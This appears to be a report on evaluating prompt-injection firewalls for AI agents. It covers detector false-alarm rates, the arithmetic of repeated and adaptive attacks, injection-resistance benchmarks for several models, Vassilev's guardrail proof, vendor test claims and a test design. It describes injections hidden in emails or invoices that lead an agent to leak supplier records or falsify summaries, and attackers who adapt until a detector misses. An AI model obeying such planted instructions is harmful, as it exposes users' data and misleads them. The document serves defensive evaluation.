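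Sheltron lets developers declare where a text came from. Labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on them from 85.6% to 4.4%. A company that chooses the wrong label could lose most of the value of such a detector.

These changes are easy to make, but they don't fix a detector that is unsuited to the data. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

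Harmless text about security can also trigger false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. It flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts that mentioned security, instructions or similar subjects, drawn from public collections.

Changing the threshold would not have solved this, because the detector often gave high scores when it was wrong. In one run on a larger set of such prompts, about a third scored 0.9 or higher. When Shire and Kim reformatted some of them, for example by wrapping them in JSON (a common data format for tool outputs), the detector flagged 81%.

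They also added harmless prompts about security to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but most false alarms on prompts from the public collections remained. Shire and Kim chose their prompts to be difficult, so 31% is not an estimate for a typical office. It could be closer to the actual rate for an IT department, whose emails often discuss passwords, phishing and suspicious instructions.

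### Attacks with different goals

A detector can also have a high overall detection rate and still miss a whole type of attack. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA includes attacks that try to change how the agent answers the user's question or make it do an unrelated task.

Attacks that insert an unrelated task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but it was trained on BIPIA's data. Among the other detectors and judges, the first version of Prompt Guard caught the most, at 39%, and none of the rest caught more than 20%. Such an attack may only waste the clerk's time, so a company might reasonably accept a low detection rate. An attack that changes the answer is more serious, because a clerk could act on a false summary of an invoice.

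The detectors and judges missed different attacks. The Sheltron detector caught 87% of the attacks meant to change the assistant's answer but only 16% of one group of attacks in code. The Qwen judge caught 61% of that group but 1% of the attacks on the answer. Liu prompted the judges to decide whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. This wording probably made them less likely to flag changes to the answer, but Liu did not test another prompt.

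Giving Sheltron, a small classifier, the user's request did not help either. In Liu's test, detection on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and at the default threshold Sheltron flagged 69.7% of τ-bench's harmless outputs, up from 4.4%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it.

Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four versions of its instructions. The most cautious version caught 11% of indirect injections with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. A version that told the judge to act as a security analyst caught 93% with a false-positive rate of 18.9%, and it flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

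## Attackers who adapt and try repeatedly

Most published detection rates come from a fixed set of attacks written before the test. A real attacker can see what the firewall blocked and change the next attempt. A rate measured on a fixed set is therefore best read as an upper bound, because an attacker can also use attacks outside it. Published defences that scored well on fixed attacks have done far worse against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

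Attackers differ in how much they can learn from a failure. The clerk who wants a fake login page sees each refusal and can reword the request within seconds. The fraudster who hides a request for a supplier list in an invoice usually sees no response. If the list doesn't arrive, the fraudster can't tell whether the firewall blocked the email, the model didn't follow the request or nobody asked the agent to read the email.

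### The arithmetic of repetition

If a detector catches a share d of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is:

chance of at least one miss = 1 − dᵏ

A detector that catches 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Detection rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
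| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The same formula applies to the whole system if d is the share of attempts that fail for any reason.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A detector that always gives the same text the same score will block the hundredth copy of an email if it blocked the first. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from November 2025 that show a milder version of this effect. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. They were lower probably because some attacks work easily and others hardly ever do, so repeating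 the hard ones adds little.

Adaptation has the opposite effect. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, so the formula understates the risk.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Agents that share a model and a firewall will tend to resist or fail together, so the chance of any success is lower, but a success could affect many companies at once.

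### Rate limits, bans and alerts

A company can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose it bans an account after the tenth flagged message. If the detector catches 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one gets through before the ban is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Banning after the first flagged message would cut this to 1%. But if the detector also flags 1% of harmless messages, a legitimate user would have a 63% chance of being banned within 100 messages under this stricter rule.

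A rate limit makes a given number of attempts take longer, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the firewall misses one of them. At five attempts a day, 100 attempts take 20 days, which gives the security team time to notice the alerts and respond.

Banning accounts is more likely to block the innocent employee whose account reads a malicious invoice than the fraudster who sent it, because the fraudster can write from a new address each time. The security team would have to link the alerts in some other way, such as by similar wording or by the address where the stolen data was meant to go.

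An attacker who has a copy of the same detector can test it in private without setting off an alert, and none of these measures counts those tests.

### Why evaluators count attempts

Repetition can work even if the attacker learns nothing, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. The US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed this in January 2025 with an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. In the same evaluation, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one developed for the test succeeded 81% of the time.

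That model is long out of date, but the reason for counting attempts still holds. A planted instruction may get many attempts without further work by the attacker. If the fraudster's request ends up in a shared folder, it gets another chance whenever a clerk's agent opens that folder. The success rate for one attempt is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a document that agents will read 50 times.

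### How well current models resist injection

CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers later helped Gray Swan build a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. It has 37 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing those that worked against several models. Anthropic published the following results on 1 September 2026 in its system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the new model's abilities and risks.

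| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against injection. Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their public services, which may include such safeguards, so the comparison probably doesn't favour Claude in that respect.

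Fable 5.1's rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could easily be half or double that. Most of the successes came when the agent operated a computer through its screen. At 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for those agents, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for agents that call tools. The wholesaler's agent, which uses email and database tools, is in the last group.

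These attacks are still fixed and were not designed for Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions typically do worse on the benchmark because competitors tailor their attacks to them. It leaves those models out of its comparison. A determined attacker who tailored attacks to Fable 5.1 would probably do better than 1%.

Opus 5's results illustrate how much a score depends on the set of attacks. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, the figure was 4.8%. The later test also let Anthropic's misuse classifiers pass some requests to an older model, but attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often with and without that step, so the new attacks more likely caused the increase.

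Anthropic has since released two more models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested, so a model that resists injection may still comply with a dishonest user. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews its system card.

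VentureBeat reported in February that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 gave no attack success rates by number of attempts. The Decoder reported that attack success rates for models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in Gray Swan's November 2025 test. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What safeguards add to the model

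The clearest comparison with and without safeguards is for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports the figures from the model's February 2026 system card. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, so a persistent attacker would still have got through more often than not. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

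Anthropic now combines its injection probes with Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that attacks' success rate is about zero when Opus 5 runs with both. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's browser agent also resisted attack in all 129 test scenarios. That is a very good result, but it would not be surprising even if 1% of such scenarios were vulnerable.

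A separate firewall reduces the number of successful attacks only if it catches some that the model would obey. Suppose a company's agent receives 10,000 injections and would obey ten of them. A firewall with a 90% detection rate stops 9,000. If those include nine of the ten dangerous ones, one attack succeeds. If they include only two, eight succeed, even though the detection rate is the same. The second case is quite possible because the detector and the model may fail on the same inputs. A company therefore can't multiply the two layers' failure rates to estimate how many attacks will succeed.

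The more resistant a model is, the more false alarms a detector raises for each successful attack it prevents. If ten tool outputs in a million contain an injection and the model follows one injection in 1,000, an agent without a detector would follow about one injection per 100 million outputs. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about 100,000 false alarms over those 100 million outputs to prevent, at most, that one success. This calculation assumes attacks that aren't tailored to the model, so the benefit could be much larger against a serious attacker. But for low-risk work with one of the most resistant models, blocking everything a text detector flags may well do more harm than good.

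The firewall is still useful because few companies run only the most resistant model, and between a quarter and half of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against many of its competitors within 15 attempts. The firewall can also check outgoing data and alert the security team to attacks that failed against the model.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) argues on mathematical grounds that every set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and in June NIST presented the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

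The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. It treats a guardrail as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then has four steps:

1. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The number of unacceptable prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Some unacceptable prompts are therefore not the output of any program that short.
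2. Suppose the checker can verify this fact for some particular prompt.
3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that prompt. This program can be short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length.
4. The program is now shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the fact for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

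The proof shows less than NIST's summary suggests. The facts the checker can't verify are about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is an attack. A firewall could block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. The prompt in the proof comes from the set that the policy already blocks.

The broad claim also has a simple counterexample. A firewall whose only rule is "block everything" is finite, and no prompt gets past it. Such a firewall is useless, so the claim has to be about guardrails that let legitimate requests through, but the theorem doesn't include that condition.

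Vassilev also gives an informal argument that applies more directly to firewalls. Language is ambiguous, and a finite set of rules can't anticipate every way of expressing a harmful request. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Real models accept only a limited length of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is far too large to test them all.

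The conclusion is probably right for any useful firewall that works by judging text, but the record of broken defences is better evidence for it than the theorem is. It applies less to defences that don't depend on recognising an attack, such as not giving the agent the tool that an attacker would need.

Even as Vassilev interprets it, the proof shows only that an evading prompt exists. It does not establish how rare such prompts are, how long it takes to find one or how much damage one could do. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding one, and that new rules can stop prompts that worked against the old ones.

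### Raising the attacker's costs

A filter that sometimes fails can still greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a model obeys 5% of the injections that reach it. Without a firewall, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. If a firewall catches 99% of injections, including 99% of those the model would obey, the average rises to 2,000, and about 1,980 of those set off an alarm. Sending 2,000 emails is easy, so the alarms are probably a greater obstacle than the extra attempts.

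Vassilev recommends this kind of security. According to NIST, the goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev proposes that companies keep searching for prompts that get through, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Nobody has shown how much this increases the resources attackers need in practice, and AI that can write and test attacks automatically may reduce them again.

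The warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Twenty real alerts are easy to miss among 10,000 false ones, and an attacker who has rehearsed elsewhere may not trigger any. Vassilev adds that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that has it too. Customers of the same firewall share its weaknesses, so one customer's report of an attack can protect the others only if the vendor updates the product before the attacker reaches them.

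## Vendor claims and independent laboratory tests

Companies that buy an AI firewall often have little evidence of how well it works beyond the figures its vendor advertises. In March 2026, for example, F5 (2026) announced that its product AI Guardrails had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 attack texts in a test by the security laboratory SecureIQLab, a detection rate of 98.36%.

### How precise the 98.36% is

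If each payload is an independent trial, the 95% interval for the true rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share blocked, 0.9836, and n is the number of payloads, 19,679. The interval runs from 98.2% to 98.5%, which looks very precise.

But the payloads in a large test are often variants of a few templates, such as one instruction in several languages or encodings. A firewall that recognises one variant will probably recognise many of the others, so 100 variants provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated attacks. A standard correction replaces n with a smaller number:

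effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of payloads per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if the results for two variants of the same template are no more alike than those for unrelated attacks, and 1 if the firewall always blocks either all of a template's variants or none. F5's announcement doesn't include the number of templates. The table uses an assumed 200 templates, or about 98 payloads each, and a version of the interval that suits rates close to 100%.

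| ρ | Effective number of payloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,679 | 98.2% to 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,832 | 97.7% to 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 396 | 96.6% to 99.2% |
| 1 | 200 | 95.5% to 99.4% |

In the last row, the firewall could be missing anything from 0.6% to 4.5% of attacks.

Even the widest of these intervals applies only to attacks like those in the test. AI Guardrails blocked 99.33% of prompt injections in the larger test, but F5 reports that it blocked only 95% when SecureIQLab tested it together with F5's web application firewall. The share missed was therefore about seven times as high in the combined test, although the laboratory and AI Guardrails product were the same. F5 published both results in one announcement without explaining the difference.

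### What the figure leaves out

F5 says it "engaged" SecureIQLab, which suggests that F5 paid for the test, though it doesn't say so directly. The company also says it had no part in designing or running the test. Payment wouldn't make the result wrong, but a vendor that commissions a test may be able to keep a bad result private, so buyers could be seeing only good results.

All 19,679 payloads were attacks, so the 98.36% doesn't measure false alarms. F5's public summaries give a false-positive figure only for its web application firewall, which avoided false alarms 93.4% of the time. The full report on AI Guardrails, which F5 sends to people who fill in a form, may include a false-positive figure for that product. *Beyond Benchmarks*, by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, uses the F5 test as an example and treats false-positive rates as a core requirement for buyers.

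The attacks fell into ten categories, and F5's summaries give scores for six. The highest is 99.72%, for toxic output, and the lowest is 95.7%, for unsafe output. The announcement includes the highest score but not the lowest, which appears on a separate product page. The 98.36% figure is a simple share of all payloads, so a category with many easy attacks would raise it. F5 doesn't give the number of payloads in each category.

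F5's product page labels the prompt-injection score as "direct prompt injection", so the score wouldn't help the wholesaler estimate how many malicious invoices the product would catch. F5's summaries also omit the product's version and settings, so buyers can't check whether they would be installing what SecureIQLab tested.

### SecureIQLab's own comparison

SecureIQLab also planned a comparison that no vendor commissioned. In its March 2026 test plan, SecureIQLab lists 18 products it considered, including those of F5, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Google, but not Microsoft's or Amazon's. The test has 32 scenarios:

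- Eight cover what users send to the model, such as direct injections and card numbers.
- Thirteen cover what the model produces, such as leaked records and harmful commands.
- Three cover documents that the system retrieves, including one with a hidden injection.
- Eight check whether the product blocks harmless text.

The harmless texts are deliberately difficult. They include security training about prompt injection, a malicious message quoted for analysis, order numbers that could be mistaken for passwords, and a long contract to summarise. But most are things a person would type or upload, not the database records an agent reads. In Liu's comparison of 15 detectors, false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on tool outputs.

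The plan leaves out standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP. Its scenario on excessive agency checks only whether a product can stop unsafe plug-in calls, not how well it protects a complete agent. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that a product could protect the wholesaler's agent.

SecureIQLab tests each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and no further tuning. It uses both automated and manual attacks and runs each test case several times. A product gets 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, 25% for logging it without blocking it, and 0% for doing neither.

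The resulting score combines blocking and logging, so it isn't a detection rate. A product that blocked every attack but logged none would score 75%, the same as one that blocked and logged three quarters of the attacks and missed the rest. SecureIQLab also weights some scenarios more heavily than others and doesn't explain in the plan how false alarms affect the score.

### Who pays for the comparison and who can dispute it

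SecureIQLab funds the comparison, but vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors that do well have the most reason to buy that right, so the laboratory could earn more from a test that many products pass. F5 had also engaged SecureIQLab for its own test in the same quarter. The plan declares no known conflicts of interest in how SecureIQLab selects vendors, but this does not rule out commercial ties to them.

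Vendors see their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. SecureIQLab retests a product only if it confirms a configuration error, and it applies any change in scoring to every vendor. This process should correct mistakes that lower a vendor's score, but a vendor has little reason to report a mistake that raises it.

SecureIQLab doesn't let a vendor withdraw from a test just because its product did badly. It accepts a withdrawal if the product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if the laboratory decides that publishing the results would not serve the public interest. It then lists the product as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published". The public-interest exception is vague, but the second label at least lets buyers know that a result exists.

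The plan follows a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the publication date. As of early December, no results appear to be public.

In June, SecureIQLab also released three reports comparing products that protect websites and their programming interfaces in the Asia-Pacific region. According to *SecureIQLab publishes APAC cloud WAAP validation reports* (Mitchell, 2026), vendors gave the laboratory access to their products but did not pay to take part and had no control over what it published.

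Thales' *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2026) advertises a related comparison of 12 products, in which the company's Imperva firewall scored 100% for security and had no false positives. The result is strong, but a test in which a product makes no mistakes can't show what kind of attack would get past it.

### NSS Labs and its vendor partners

Another testing company, NSS Labs, published a methodology in April 2026 that does cover agents. NSS Labs (2026) lists eight areas: prompt injection, data exfiltration, resilience, policy enforcement, agents and their tools, logging and auditing, performance, and integration with different models. The tests use hundreds of thousands of attack variations, so the number of distinct templates behind them will matter too.

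NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune a product to the test. It fits the tests to the features that each vendor documents publicly, and it doesn't intend to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, but two products may face different tests, so a buyer would have to check which tests each one took before comparing their results.

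Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is the programme's lead partner. AI firewall vendors contributed to the work that preceded it. In March, NSS Labs published two papers it had developed with F5, AWS and Microsoft on how to evaluate AI security. NSS Labs' *Evaluating enterprise AI security* names five employees of those three companies as contributors. Its seven areas of evaluation closely match seven of the eight in the later methodology, which adds performance.

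Vendors know a lot about how these products fail, so their help may have made the criteria more realistic. It may also have steered the criteria towards problems their own products handle well. Withholding test cases reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because a vendor that helped choose the topics already knows roughly what to prepare for.

F5 has also used the papers in its marketing. Its *Third-party testing* lists the NSS Labs research alongside SecureIQLab's results, although the research doesn't measure any product. F5's online copy of the second paper includes an ad for the SecureIQLab test.

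The paper is still right to recommend that vendors disclose how they tested, what the test did not cover and how many false positives accompanied their detection rate. F5's public summaries of the 98.36% result don't meet that standard. Five days before F5 announced the score, a marketing director acknowledged in the company's *Setting the standard* (2026) that the industry had no broadly accepted, rigorous standards for judging whether AI security controls work.

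NSS Labs does not appear to have published any results for AI protection systems as of early December, but this year it has published results for cloud services that screen employees' internet traffic. In *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection*, NSS Labs gives the exact software version, reports that it used the recommended or default configuration, and offers the full report for free. Buyers could reasonably ask for the same details about an AI firewall.

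### A vendor's comparison with its rivals

One published comparison does include Microsoft and Amazon. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on 1,018 texts and ranked DKnownAI Guard first. It appears to be a vendor's test of its own product against competitors. The researchers work for Beijing Caizhi Tech and don't state the company's relationship to DKnownAI, but they call an earlier evaluation of DKnownAI Guard "our previous work" and devote a section to the product's advantages.

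The texts came from eight public datasets whose creators had labelled all these texts as malicious or harmful. The researchers reviewed each text by hand and decided that a firewall should block 852 and allow 166. They then sent all the texts to each product.

| Product | Attacks and harmful requests blocked, out of 852 | Acceptable texts allowed, out of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 150 (90.4%) |
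| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 145 (87.3%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 149 (89.8%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 142 (85.5%) |

DKnownAI's lead is small in both columns. It blocked ten more texts than Lakera and allowed one more than AWS. The reviewers who decided which texts were harmful worked for the company that makes DKnownAI, so even honest reviewers might have used the same criteria for harm as the product. If they had judged ten texts differently, DKnownAI's lead over Lakera could have disappeared. The paper doesn't report how many people reviewed each text or how often they agreed.

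The 166 acceptable texts also don't represent ordinary work well. They are borderline cases from attack datasets, as the researchers acknowledge, so DKnownAI's false-positive rate of nearly 10% probably overstates how often it would block office email. The wholesaler can't tell from this test whether the true rate is 1% or 0.01%, and that difference would matter far more to it than the order of the products in the table.

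The settings also differed between products. The researchers counted an Azure result as a block if any category of harmful content had a severity above zero. For Lakera, they counted only high-confidence findings, which may have lowered its detection rate.

The results also combine two tasks, detecting attacks on an agent and detecting requests for hateful, violent or otherwise harmful content. A product got credit if either its attack detector or its content filter reacted. The paper does not report the two tasks separately, so a product could rank well by recognising hate speech while missing many injections. DKnownAI or any of its rivals may also have trained on some of these public datasets.

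In some respects, this comparison is more open than F5's announcement. The researchers name their datasets, give the count for every product and explain how they turned each product's response into a verdict. Lakera's 95.3% may be the most believable figure, because the competitor that reported it had no reason to exaggerate it, but it, too, applies only to this mixture of public attacks.

### Certificates, directories and the right to test

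A pass certificate can be even less informative than a percentage. In September 2026, a laboratory of the China Electronics Standardization Institute announced its first results for "AI firewalls". A Huawei product met the requirements of an industry standard, according to *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Eastday (东方网). The report gives no detection or false-positive rates. It describes a network firewall that uses AI to recognise malicious traffic, so the certificate doesn't appear to be about protecting AI agents.

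Product directories don't make up for the lack of independent tests. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on 20 November 2026, each checked against the vendor's site or another public source. The entries for Akamai, Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and F5 were labelled "Lab: pending", which suggests that the index had no test results of its own for them.

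A company may therefore have to run its own test, but its contract may restrict testing. Some software contracts also forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission, which keeps the findings from other buyers. NSS Labs regards restrictions on customer testing as a sign of an immature vendor and advises buyers to negotiate the right to attack the product periodically. A company should ask for that right, and for permission to share the results, before it signs.

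## A test that would justify trust in a detection rate

Suppose the wholesaler is considering a firewall for the agent that reads its email and looks up supplier and customer records. Official guidance covers only part of the test it needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers setting objectives, running a test and reporting the results, but only for automated benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, excludes attacks by human testers and tests of agents from its best-practice document. In August, the American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2026), announced another NIST draft, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, but the wholesaler would have to work out the details itself.

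### Fix the threat and the loss

The wholesaler should first write down who the attacker is and which losses it wants to prevent. Here the attacker is an outsider who can send email to the agent's inbox but can't change the clerk's request, the agent's software or the firewall. The main loss is a supplier's or customer's record reaching someone who has no right to it. The second is a clerk paying the wrong account because of a false summary.

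Without this step, a good average could hide a bad result for the kind of loss that matters. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average attack success rate of 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The rate was high for running a malicious program and low for stealing data. A firewall could improve such an average by stopping only the harmless emails.

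The wholesaler should also set its pass marks in advance, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure afterwards. It might require the firewall to have a false-positive rate below 0.1% and to block no more than 1% of legitimate tasks.

### Collect enough harmless traffic

The harmless items should come from the wholesaler's own tools, because false alarm rates on ordinary prose don't predict false alarm rates on tool outputs. The wholesaler can replay past tool calls against a copy of its systems and record the outputs. A few recordings may contain real attacks, so someone should read every item the firewall flags before counting it as a false alarm.

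If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independent harmless items raise no alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. The rule works when n is above 30. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the wholesaler needs to test about 3,000 harmless items without an alarm.

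The drawback of a 3,000-item test is that a single false alarm fails the firewall. A 10,000-item test can allow up to four false alarms and still show that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The table gives the chance that a firewall passes each test.

| True false-positive rate | No alarms in 3,000 items | At most four alarms in 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 95% |
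| 0.05% | 22% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% |

A firewall with a rate of 0.02% rarely fails the larger test but fails the smaller one almost half the time. If the recordings are easy to make, the wholesaler should use 10,000 of them.

The items also have to be independent. If the wholesaler records everything from one busy Monday, it may get 400 copies of the same delivery notice, and a firewall that passes one will probably pass them all. Drawing items at random from a whole year avoids most of this problem, even though that year's traffic also contains many similar notices. *GYROval* (2026), a study of the values that language models express, cites the underlying statistical result that whether observations count as clustered depends on how the researcher sampled them, not just on how alike they are.

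### Freeze the product and its settings

The vendor may reasonably want to adjust its product to the wholesaler's data, so the wholesaler can give it a separate set of 5,000 harmless outputs. To have a good chance of passing the larger test, the vendor should choose a threshold that flags no more than one of these outputs. The vendor should not see the 10,000 test items, because a threshold chosen on the test data makes a detector look better than it is.

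From then on, nobody should change the firewall's version, threshold or rules, or the agent's model, system prompt or tools. If the vendor updates a cloud service halfway through, the wholesaler's results will mix two versions. The vendor should therefore hold the version fixed or report every change.

The agent should also keep its normal temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that lowering it to get steadier results changes the model's behaviour and can even make the estimate less precise.

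### Use attack families the vendor hasn't seen

An attack family is a group of attacks built on the same trick, such as a fake note from the IT department. Keeping only some of a family's attacks out of the training data isn't enough to justify trust in a detection rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* found that PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% on the half of BIPIA's attacks missing from its training data. Those attacks came from the same source as the rest.

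The wholesaler should instead commission whole families from people who have not worked for the vendor, and keep those families private. NIST has started something similar for AI models. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that developers can have their models tested on data the models have never seen. The programme begins with image analysis, so it won't help with firewalls yet.

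A vendor that hosts the firewall may keep a copy of the attacks that pass through it. After a test, the wholesaler can no longer assume those attacks are secret, so it should set some attack families aside for later tests.

Suppose it commissions 60 families of attacks aimed at stealing records, each written in five languages and placed in both the body of an email and an attached invoice, for a total of 600 attacks. It also commissions 30 families aimed at producing a false summary, varied in the same way, which adds another 300.

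### Count related attacks as clusters

The 600 attacks aren't 600 independent trials. In a test with 250 maths questions in ten languages, Miller treats the translations of each question as a cluster. The correct standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average score, was 1.88 times the one that treated all 2,500 items as independent. The 2,500 items therefore gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumed independence.

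The most cautious method is to count each family once and treat it as caught only if the firewall flags all ten versions. If the firewall catches all 60 families, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of such families in which it would miss at least one version. To lower this bound to 1%, the wholesaler would need 300 families without a miss, which is probably more than it could afford.

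If the firewall misses some attacks, the wholesaler can use a clustered standard error:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over families of (sum within the family of (s − s̄))²)

Here n is the number of attacks, s is 1 for a caught attack and 0 for a missed one, and s̄ is the overall detection rate. Within a family, the differences from s̄ add up if all versions are caught or all are missed, but partly cancel if the results are unrelated.

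Suppose the firewall catches 558 of the 600 attacks, or 93%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But if 40 of the 42 misses come from four families that the firewall missed completely, and the other two come from a fifth, the margin is about 6 points. The wholesaler would also learn more from reading the attacks in those four families than from the 93% figure.

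*GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters (here, families) for this method, below which the formula tends to understate the uncertainty. The 60 theft families are just enough, but the result for the 30 false-summary families will be rough. The wholesaler can use the library from *evalci* (2026) for these calculations. *evalci* also reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. The gap between two firewalls with similar scores could easily be insignificant too.

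### Compare four arms

A detection rate doesn't show how many of the detected attacks would have succeeded without the firewall, since the model may resist them on its own. The wholesaler should run the same attacks and the same 300 harmless tasks in each of four arms. The invented results below show why it needs all four.

| Arm | Thefts that succeed on the first attempt, out of 600 | Harmless tasks completed, out of 300 |
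|---|---|---|
| No defence | 180 | 276 |
| The model's own safeguards | 30 | 273 |
| Firewall alone | 60 | 264 |
| Both | 24 | 261 |

The firewall prevents two thirds of the thefts compared with no defence, but the wholesaler would run the model's safeguards anyway. Added to those safeguards, the firewall prevents only six more thefts and stops the agent from completing 12 more harmless tasks.

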